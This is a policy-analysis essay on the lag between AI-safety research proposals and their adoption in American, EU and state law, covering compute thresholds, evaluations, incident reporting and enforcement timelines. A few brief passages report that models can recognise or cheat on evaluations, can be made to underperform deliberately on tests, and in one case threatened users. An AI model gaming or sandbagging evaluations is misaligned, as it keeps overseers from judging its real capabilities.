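The defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a donor can have a great deal of influence without giving instructions. A donor's choice of which subjects to fund affects which experts are available when an official needs one. CSIS notes that some of the campaign groups active on both the EU code and the American state bills had the same philanthropic funders. Still, money did not guarantee success. SB 1047 failed despite support from well-funded safety groups, and the executive order that RAND helped to write also dealt at length with discrimination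 and workers' rights. RAND's involvement also does not show who chose the figure of 10^26.

### Citations, and research that nobody has reviewed

When an American federal agency writes a regulation, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Anyone can submit research in a comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 AI-related dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They excluded very short comments, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical ones from mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

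Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other type of organisation, though more than those from private individuals. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. These figures weigh against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, so a company that cites little may still have a lot of influence.

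Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices before a regulator, and businesses as advocates, who narrow them. The data can't really support this, because the study did not examine what each citation was for, and a campaign group can cite fifty sources in favour of one policy. The figures on self-citation are more informative. Just 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

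Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research (1,867 of 4,451). Commenters of every type cited them at similar rates once the analysis allowed for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. That is well below the estimate of about 77% for computing cited in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), but many of the preprints were recent and some will still get through review.

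#### Are policy documents citing more preprints?

Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% with a finding by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne (2025), which they describe as a rise in preprint citations in AI policy documents from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The two figures probably measure different things. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, a closely related study by Suh, Bang and Han (2025), counted academic articles about AI and policy that cited at least one preprint, and it explicitly excluded official documents.

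Their combined yearly counts for the United States, Europe and South Korea rise from 3.7% of articles in 2015 to 38.5% in 2024, very close to the figures for Suh and Byrne. If both studies used the same kind of data, the 40% measures the share of academic articles that cite any preprint, while the 41.9% measures the share of individual citations in public comments. An article with one preprint among a hundred references would count fully towards the 40%. The rise is therefore good evidence that researchers who write about AI policy now rely on preprints, but not that governments do.

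The growth was also uneven. The American share reached 50.4% in 2023 and fell to 37.8% the following year. Suh and colleagues link the growth to the pandemic and ChatGPT, but they ran no statistical tests, and the largest American increase came in 2018, before either. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) found that, across all fields, nearly one in five journal articles cited a preprint at the peak in 2021. It also found that a growing share of these citations went to preprints that no journal or similar body had vetted.

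#### Speed against quality

Suh and colleagues note that peer review can take from six months to two years. The executive order came too soon after the papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and the 10^26 threshold for peer review to be finished. If the drafters had accepted only reviewed research, they would probably have had to leave out both the evaluations and the threshold.

Officials can rely on a preprint before anyone independent has checked its methods. During the pandemic, politicians and journalists cited preprints that later proved unreliable, and people outside a field may not notice that a paper is unreviewed. Expert judgement can replace some of the missing checks. Bommasani explains that the International AI Safety Report accepts unreviewed work if the report's authors consider the work original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. An official with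 a deadline and no technical staff can't easily make the same assessment.

Peer reviewers can catch a faulty experiment, but they might well have let the figure of 10^26 stand, since the paper gave it only as an example. It would have helped more than peer review if an official had asked for a justification of the figure.

A citation also doesn't show that anyone adopted the research. Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect of comments on regulators, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They refer to a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it before rejecting it.

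The AI Act and SB 53 did not go through this American procedure, but the Department of Commerce did invite public comments on its unfinished reporting rule.

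## From enactment to a working duty

The Department of Commerce never finished its reporting rule. It published a proposal in September 2024, more than ten months after Executive Order 14110 told it to collect reports from AI developers, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lags between research and the order look very short because they are measured to the date the order was signed. But developers have to change what they do only once a duty takes effect, and they have little reason to fear a penalty until an authority has the power and staff to check on them.

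| Text | Signed | Duties begin | Authority can penalise breaches | Early official steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, company reports | 30 October 2023 | Commerce to require reports by 28 January 2024 | No final rule before revocation on 20 January 2025 | Rule proposed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for older models | Requests for information in late August 2026 |
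| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Official statement on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Registration opened on 10 November 2026 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As each duty begins | Not yet in force |

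The gap between signing and application was about three months in California and thirteen months in the EU, and it will be twelve in New York. California could start quickly because its law mainly asks large developers to publish documents that many of them already had. In Europe, experts first had to write a code of practice.

### What survived the executive order

Guidance came fastest, with NIST publishing its profile for generative AI in July 2024, the month it was due. A lasting rule for companies took longer because it had to go through public comment. In the meantime, the order gave the department until 28 January 2024 to require reports. On that timetable, the reporting duty could have lasted 358 days. California's duties will have applied for longer than that by the end of 2026.

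The revocation ended the reporting duty, but some of the order's other results remained. NIST's profile had always been voluntary, so it did not depend on the order, and testers were still using it in 2026. The government's testing institute continued under a new name. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that California, New York and Illinois all use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois adopted it more than seventeen months after the revocation.

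The executive branch can act even faster when dealing with a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe both episodes in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* and report that informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks.

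The controls on Anthropic covered Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. According to the Mint opinion article *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the controls at first barred only non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, about two weeks after imposing it, once Anthropic adjusted the model's protections.

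No legislature could have written a rule in two weeks, and speed matters when a dangerous model is already available. But the department had to use a power designed for exports, so a restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The June episode supports their view, at least on stability. Other developers could learn little from it about what they would have to do before releasing their own models.

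### Europe's year of duties without penalties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Developers had seen the final code of practice only 23 days before the duties began. With immediate enforcement, the AI Office could have penalised them for not yet using methods they had barely had time to read about.

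The Commission still received information during that year. In spring 2026 Anthropic briefed it on the cyber capabilities and risks of Mythos, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The company had signed the code and was already in regular contact with the AI Office. A duty can therefore have some effect before anyone can enforce it, mostly on companies that want a good relationship with their future supervisor.

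Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and requests for information followed later that month, 26 months after the Act was signed. A request is an early step in supervision and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

Developers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They trained these models before the rules applied and may not have kept all the records the Act requires, so some delay is reasonable. The delay probably matters little for the most capable models, since companies replace those every few months. It matters more for models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, because people can keep using them for as long as they like.

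Legislators changed a different part of the timetable in 2026. A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the start of the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. An earlier round of talks had collapsed, mainly over machinery and medical devices. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, while his coalition partners urged European lawmakers not to weaken them.

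The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on schedule the following week. The AI Office can therefore enforce the rules that legislators added in 2023 well before the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal apply.

Some of the Act's supporting bodies were late too. The Advisory Forum is the only formal way for civil society to take part in carrying out the Act. Applications to join it closed in September 2025, but seven months later the Forum still did not exist. At that point, 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office for a timetable. They complained that the talks on simplifying the Act had meanwhile involved a small group, mainly from industry.

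Legal power and technical ability do not always develop in the same place. The Future of Life Institute summarises a comparison of European and British responses to Mythos by Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain. Britain's AI Security Institute published thorough tests of the model's cyber capabilities within six days, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office has a legal basis for overseeing such a model if the developer plans to sell it in Europe, and Farrell wants the office to build up British-style expertise. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun, but a regulator that can demand access to a model still needs staff who know how to test it.

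### California's first year

SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026, before the state had released its official reporting system. Developers with something to report had to use interim contact details on the website of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, according to *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq article for company lawyers. Cal OES has since opened its portal.

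The statute also leaves some important terms undefined. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the law doesn't define "discover". An engineer might see odd behaviour in a log three weeks before a safety team confirms its cause. Mondaq advised companies to define such terms for themselves. Until the state or a court settles the meaning, a developer can influence when its deadline starts.

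In November 2026, more than a year after the statute was signed, *Trust but Verify* still treated basic questions as open, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. The statute's computation and revenue thresholds settle the first question for now. The level of detail is harder to settle by formula. A vague framework is easy to follow and hard to enforce, because a developer breaks the law only if it departs from something it has clearly promised.

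According to the Carnegie study, these early choices are likely to affect how California manages AI risks for years. The study also concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, meaning the people and organisations able to examine developers' claims. The approach relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the claims.

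People disagree about whether SB 53 gives them the means to do that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against SB 53 as a national ceiling and had reason to stress its faults, but Governor Newsom had also said that the bill "does a little, not enough". The events of 2026 mostly support the criticism. Hugging Face, independent researchers and journalists exposed several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and there is no public sign that a report under SB 53 revealed any of them.

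Whistleblowers can sue a developer that retaliates against them, but the National Law Review notes that private citizens cannot sue over other breaches of the law. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties, so enforcement depends on how one office uses its staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that the office was building in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, as Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports. In the same interview he discussed chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors and an investigation into sexualised images from xAI's chatbot. Such cases take up the time of the same lawyers who have to work on frontier safety.

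No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 relied on older laws. The lack of penalties in the first year doesn't prove that companies complied, since the state may have had too little information to notice a breach.

Senator Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge a law that had applied for only a month (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He also predicted that the outside audits dropped from his earlier bill could return under California's next governor, so a change of government could strengthen a duty as well as end one.

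*Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally supports free markets, is more favourable to the law. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 53 could apply so soon partly because it relied on transparency, so nobody had to agree on a standard test first. The official specification for red-teaming was still unpublished eight months after the law took effect. But without an agreed standard, officials have little to compare a developer's test results with.

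### New York and Illinois prepare

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law will apply more than eighteen months later. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and legislators agreed on changes, which became law on 27 March 2026. The changes added California's computation and revenue thresholds, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains.

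Legislators rewrote the act before it had applied to anyone. Under this history's definitions, the act was enacted in December 2025, but a developer that read it then would have prepared for somewhat different duties than those in the rewritten act.

New York's RAISE Act created a supervisory office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, nine months after she signed the act and 102 days before it takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman had been general counsel at a company that sells compliance software.

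According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the office could draw on existing department staff with expertise in technology, cybersecurity and AI who were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team but had not said how large the team would be. Large developers will also pay charges to the state, which should make the office less dependent on each year's budget.

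Hochul opened the registration portal on 10 November, along with a research centre at Binghamton University that has $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Relying on academics may be easier than hiring enough engineers for a state that can't match AI companies' salaries.

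Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). New York allowed nine more months than California between signature and application, which helped it to have a portal, a supervisor and an enforcement team in place before the duties begin. California's duties began before its reporting system was ready.

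The consequences of ignoring the deadline are less clear. The state can take action against developers that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not give details, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Other breaches can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. It is a far smaller share of revenue for the leading developers, so bad publicity may deter them more than the penalty does.

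Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the National Law Review. Twelve months later, large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. The penalty for failing to file the statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

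The extra year gives auditors as well as developers time to prepare. The law requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. Much of that expertise is in the companies to be audited or in organisations that work for them, so few auditors may qualify at first. Readers may also learn little from the first reports about whether a model is dangerous, because auditors have to assess whether the developer substantially complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, and a developer can carefully follow a weak framework.

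Company resistance had weakened by then. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the Illinois House passed it unanimously, the company released a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq. Large companies often prefer similar laws to differing ones, and they may prefer a familiar state law to whatever Congress might pass instead.

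### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could still end the state duties before they have produced much evidence. Two attempts to block state AI regulation failed in 2025. The Senate voted 99–1 in the summer to remove a ban from a bill, and in the autumn House Republicans considered adding a similar one to the annual defence bill but gave up, according to DC Journal's *ai regulatory governance in 2026*.

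On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state laws with an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By the following June, states were increasingly passing the kind of laws he had warned against (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). The president can tell federal agencies to oppose a state statute, but he can't repeal it. WLF (2026), a legal foundation in Washington, concluded that overriding the states would take a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

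Supporters of an override argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, pointed to about 1,200 state AI bills. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that few bills pass and that most of those enacted have little effect on business. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies found that only 33 of 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated how private companies develop or use AI.

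The patchwork argument is even weaker for frontier models, since only three states have laws covering them and all three use the same compute threshold. Differences in reporting deadlines and audits add work, but a large developer can meet all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. The argument would be stronger if more states passed laws with different definitions or testing requirements.

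Members of Congress have since drafted federal laws to replace the state ones. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a draft that would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, the National Law Review reports. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, followed on 4 June and would block state laws about AI development for three years.

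Lawyers disagree about how much state law that second draft would remove. It would leave much of it intact, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its override of state law is so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. They may disagree partly because they are considering different laws. State laws on companion chatbots or AI in health care could survive a block on regulating AI development, but SB 53 and its successors regulate development itself. If Congress blocked them and the federal duties took another year or two to apply, developers could have no binding American duty to report an incident during that time.

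The three states' laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. A company would then file under one set of rules, and its state duties would stay in force until such a standard existed. Congress could therefore set a national standard without first overriding the state laws, though the clause would not protect those laws if Congress barred the states from regulating.

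## What the lag implies for policy preparedness

Policy preparedness means having policies tested, drafted and ready to administer before a political opportunity to adopt them arises. The lags for the four practices can support opposite conclusions about preparedness. A government that adopts an idea five months after researchers publish it may be acting quickly on good advice or adopting something unfinished. Research may also have had little effect on the timing, and the ideas that governments ignored could suggest much worse preparedness than the ones they adopted.

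### Solutions that wait for a problem

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of why an idea can go unused for years and then become policy within weeks. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* built on an older theory that organisations are full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer", in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. People develop solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or expanding an office, and look for a use later.

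Kingdon adapted this theory to government. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that he described three independent streams. In the problem stream, the public and officials come to see something as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. The political stream includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), close attention to a problem has to coincide with a viable solution and with policymakers who have a motive and an opportunity to choose it. Many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them because attention has moved elsewhere.

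Attention can shift in days, but proposals take much longer to develop. In the process Kingdon called "softening up", researchers, legislative staff and lobbyists try out ideas on each other in papers, hearings and draft bills, then revise them and try again, often for years. Cairney and Zahariadis conclude that specialists may have to produce solutions before policymakers care about the problem, and Cairney (2017) describes a successful "policy entrepreneur" as someone who already has a solution when the opportunity comes. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* uses the same comparison to say that the opportunity matters more than the advocate.

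Red-teaming fits this account well. Brundage and colleagues proposed it in 2020, but officials took it up only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI a political problem. Dangerous-capability evaluations and compute thresholds fit less well, because officials had months rather than years to get used to them. Even so, officials used the ideas that were available.

The executive order left out incident reporting, although the idea was as old as red-teaming and already had a working database. Kingdon's theory can explain the omission by policymakers' lack of motive to include it, but the same explanation could be given for any idea that fails. Cairney considers this flexibility both a weakness of the theory and the reason for its popularity, and complains that most scholars apply the theory superficially.

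How developed an idea was when the policy window opened is a better guide to preparedness than its lag. An idea published a month before the window opened has a lag of one month, however rough it was. The table uses 30 October 2023, the date of the executive order, as the opening date.

| Practice | What existed | What was missing | What the order did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Two large experiments and several company exercises | An agreed method and a standard for passing | Defined it and required companies to report results |
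| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A plan and early tests of AI agents | Reliable tests for most of the dangers | Defined a class of models by danger and commissioned tests |
| Compute thresholds | An example figure and a design for inspections | A justification for the figure | Used the figure |
| Incident reporting | A public database based largely on news | An agreed definition of an AI incident | Imposed no duty on model developers |

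The drafters had wording and a number to use, but none of the four practices had a procedure that an agency had tried out. They omitted the idea with the longest-running working system.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of scientists, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may choose a measure that proves useless or harmful. If it waits for strong evidence and the technology improves quickly, AI may cause harm before that evidence is available.

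In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" to address it. They also set four milestones for researchers: classify the ways AI could cause harm, measure the marginal risk of each, classify the possible policies, and write a blueprint matching policies to different conditions in society. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people can already do, for example with a search engine. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further, saying governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks.

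The compute threshold best supports the case for more caution. Researchers gave 10^26 operations as an illustration, and the figure is now in the laws of three states without a published derivation. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a broader complaint about the European law in *A Moving Target*. He argues that its drafters kept targeting the technology of the day, and developers then moved on, for example by using computation after training to improve models.

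*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that waiting may not produce the evidence. Companies decide what outsiders learn about their systems. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the behaviour but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court could later read the documents. A good record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

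*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also treats demands for evidence as a familiar way to delay regulation. It presents three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and asks readers to guess their sources. They come from a doctor who testified on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The paper further objects that five of Bommasani's group, including founders of AI companies, did not disclose commercial affiliations in their article. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

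The comparison with tobacco is unfair in one respect. By 1965 there was extensive evidence that smoking killed people, and the doctor was asking Congress to discount it. In 2024 nobody could have shown that an AI model had caused a mass-casualty attack, so a sincere sceptic would have written much the same letter as a cynical lobbyist. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

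The reply is more convincing when it distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. A process rule governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to document and report, because that duty would reduce the ignorance.

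Most of what governments adopted from the four practices is process regulation, even the AI Act's duty to test. Bommasani's group reserved its high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, so the two sides disagree less about these laws than their rhetoric suggests. Their dispute matters much more for licensing requirements or bans on release.

By February 2025, governments had still adopted only some of the available process regulations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence and checks them against the rules of seven jurisdictions at that time. The EU had nine in full and five in part. The United States had one in full, its testing institute, and two in part, both of which were only proposals. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, although such comparisons could give companies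 a reason to match the best practice in the industry.

The history of incident reporting also weakens the case for waiting. California legislated more than five years after the proposal, yet its definition did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The extra time did not produce a mature rule, partly because legislators were trying to pass a bill the governor would sign.

### Was research the bottleneck?

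Some advocates of AI regulation think their field does too much research and too little lobbying. They estimate that about three people study American AI policy for every one who promotes it to politicians, and they want to reverse that ratio. In their view, the central problem is already well understood. A company that releases a model early collects the profits, while other people suffer much of any harm the model does. These advocates want more lobbying because a law could change that incentive and more research won't.

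They also doubt that waiting would make a campaign easier. Companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears, and advocates learn to deal with opposition mainly through practice. Legislation is slow even when it is popular. On an optimistic estimate, a bill introduced in May 2025 with overwhelming support would not have affected companies until October 2027, because Congress has to pass it and an agency then has to hire staff and write the detailed rules.

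Critics answer that advocacy can backfire. Much of the early effort went through the Biden administration, which may have made AI safety look like a Democratic cause and encouraged Republicans to undo that work. Others point out that companies can adopt a good technical safeguard without any law, because customers don't want a dangerous product. Money is also easier to move into advocacy than people are, since few computer scientists are good lobbyists.

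Advocates disagree about the executive order. Some think it was a mistake to rely on an order that only one party supported, particularly one that would have let a company report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Others think that having to report the result would have given the company a strong reason to fix the problem, but the reporting rule never took effect, so this was never tested.

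Politics explains the dates of enactment better than research does. Newsom vetoed one bill with incident reporting and signed a weaker one a year later, and very little of the difference came from new findings about incidents. State capacity (the staff, money and authority to carry out a policy) explains some of what happened next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year for the federal testing centre. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, suggests $50–100 million. Support for a larger centre therefore comes from more than one side of American politics.

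Research mattered more to whether a legal duty could work than to whether it passed. Lobbying could not have produced a reliable test. Red-teaming still has no agreed standard, and models can recognise evaluations or cheat on them, whatever a statute requires.

Leicht also doubts that the policy research is finished. Writing just after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, he was glad the ban had failed but admitted he could not say with confidence what comprehensive AI policy the United States should adopt. He thinks this uncertainty made the ban harder to fight, because its opponents could not name a broad programme they wanted states to pass. Research can also strengthen a campaign, because politicians who want to lead on an issue need something to propose.

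### What lawmakers left out

The four practices are a favourable sample because all of them entered law or policy. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that supplied the 10^26 figure, also discussed licensing for frontier models, which would require developers to get official permission for certain activities. The drafters of the executive order used the figure but did not require licences.

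The table lists four proposals that had not become general duties in American law by November 2026.

| Proposal | Date | Position in American law | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of near misses, from Brundage and colleagues | April 2020 | No general duty on developers | At least 79 months |
| Chips that record training for inspectors, from Shavit | March 2023 | No duty; the technology still needs prototypes | At least 44 months |
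| No deployment of models that pose extreme risks, from Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | Removed from New York's bill; absent from SB 53 | At least 42 months |
| Licences for frontier models, from Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | No licence required; the 2026 order on frontier models disclaims one | At least 40 months |

Including these cases raises the median lag considerably. The four successful practices took 5, 7, 42 and 65 months from proposal to first American enactment, with a median of 24.5. Adding the four unfinished proposals at their minimum lengths gives 5, 7, 40, 42, 42, 44, 65 and 79 months. The median is then at least 42, and it will rise if the unfinished cases stay unfinished. The exact figure means little because it depends on which four unfinished proposals are chosen, but any set that had already waited this long would also raise the median.

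Three of the missing proposals would let an outsider stop a developer or inspect its work, whereas the adopted rules mostly require developers to describe what they do. Even when American legislators adopted a practice, they tended to drop its more intrusive parts, such as compulsory outside testing. The short lags therefore show how quickly a government can adopt a definition or a reporting duty, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to adopt a power to refuse permission.

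Lawmakers may have had good reasons to reject a proposal, so its failure doesn't prove that they were unprepared. A licensing office would need a way to decide which models are safe, and the available tests are weak. Licensing could also protect established companies from competitors that can't afford the process. But a government that might want to license models after a disaster would need to solve those problems beforehand, and the rejection of licensing in 2023 gave officials little reason to try.

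### How far AI moves during a lag

A two-year lag costs more in a field that changes quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a lag of L months multiplies it by:

growth = 2^(L/D)

IFP estimates that the length of software engineering tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every 7 months. At that rate, it grows about 11-fold (2^(24/7)) over a 24-month lag. If models could manage one-hour tasks when researchers proposed a rule, later models could manage 11-hour tasks when the rule became law. Growth has been faster in recent years, and in June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows 64-fold (2^6) over the same lag, from one hour to eight full working days.

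The table applies three lags to a new proposal.

| Lag | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as for evaluations and the executive order | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| 42 months, as for red-teaming and the executive order | 64 times | About 1,450 times |

The last figure assumes that exponential growth continues for three and a half years, which is far from certain. The measurements are also uncertain, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of about 24 depending on how it counted cheating. With a doubling time of seven months, that range is equivalent to about 32 months of progress.

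Task length also does not measure risk. METR's time horizon is based on tasks that a model completes half the time, and a model that unreliable may be useless to an attacker who gets only one attempt. A short answer about a virus can be more dangerous than a week of accounting work. After an 11-fold increase in task length, a test written at the start of the lag will probably be too easy, but the danger will not necessarily be 11 times greater.

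Some technical changes could make a test irrelevant rather than just easy to pass. The Centre for Future Generations notes that current evaluations assume a developer finishes training a model before releasing it. If a model kept learning from its work after release, its test results would describe an earlier version.

The lag is most concerning for the automation of AI research, which could happen before proposals to govern it become law. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. A proposal published in August 2026 would become law in December 2028 if it took 28 months, as evaluations did to reach SB 53, or in January 2032 if it took 65 months, as incident reporting did. The companies' forecasts may be wrong, and the companies benefit when investors believe them. IFP adds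 that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest its recent Mythos models are improving on a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration by August 2026.

### Rules that can change without a new law

Legislators can try to shorten the lag by passing conditional rules in advance. These rules impose a duty that takes effect only if a specified event happens later, such as a model reaching a certain score. Company safety frameworks already use the same approach.

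Leicht thinks conditional rules work better in theory than in practice. A vague condition, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure whether the law applies to them. If the condition is precise, companies can train a model to suit the test or have it underperform deliberately. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect when it passes and may never have one.

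The 2026 executive order on frontier models partly avoids the first difficulty, because developers can't easily train for a classified benchmark, but the order's consequences are voluntary. Leicht's objection about political credit is weaker for executive action, which needs no majority in Congress, but the objection remains a serious obstacle to a statute.

Delegated updating keeps the duty in force and lets an agency change the details. The Commission can revise the AI Act's compute threshold without a new legislative vote, but its delay in doing so shows that the political argument about which companies the rule should cover remains. Some American advocates have drafted a bill that would create an office solely to revise technical standards and give citizens a right to demand a response to new threats. This would make delay more visible, but it would require funding another agency.

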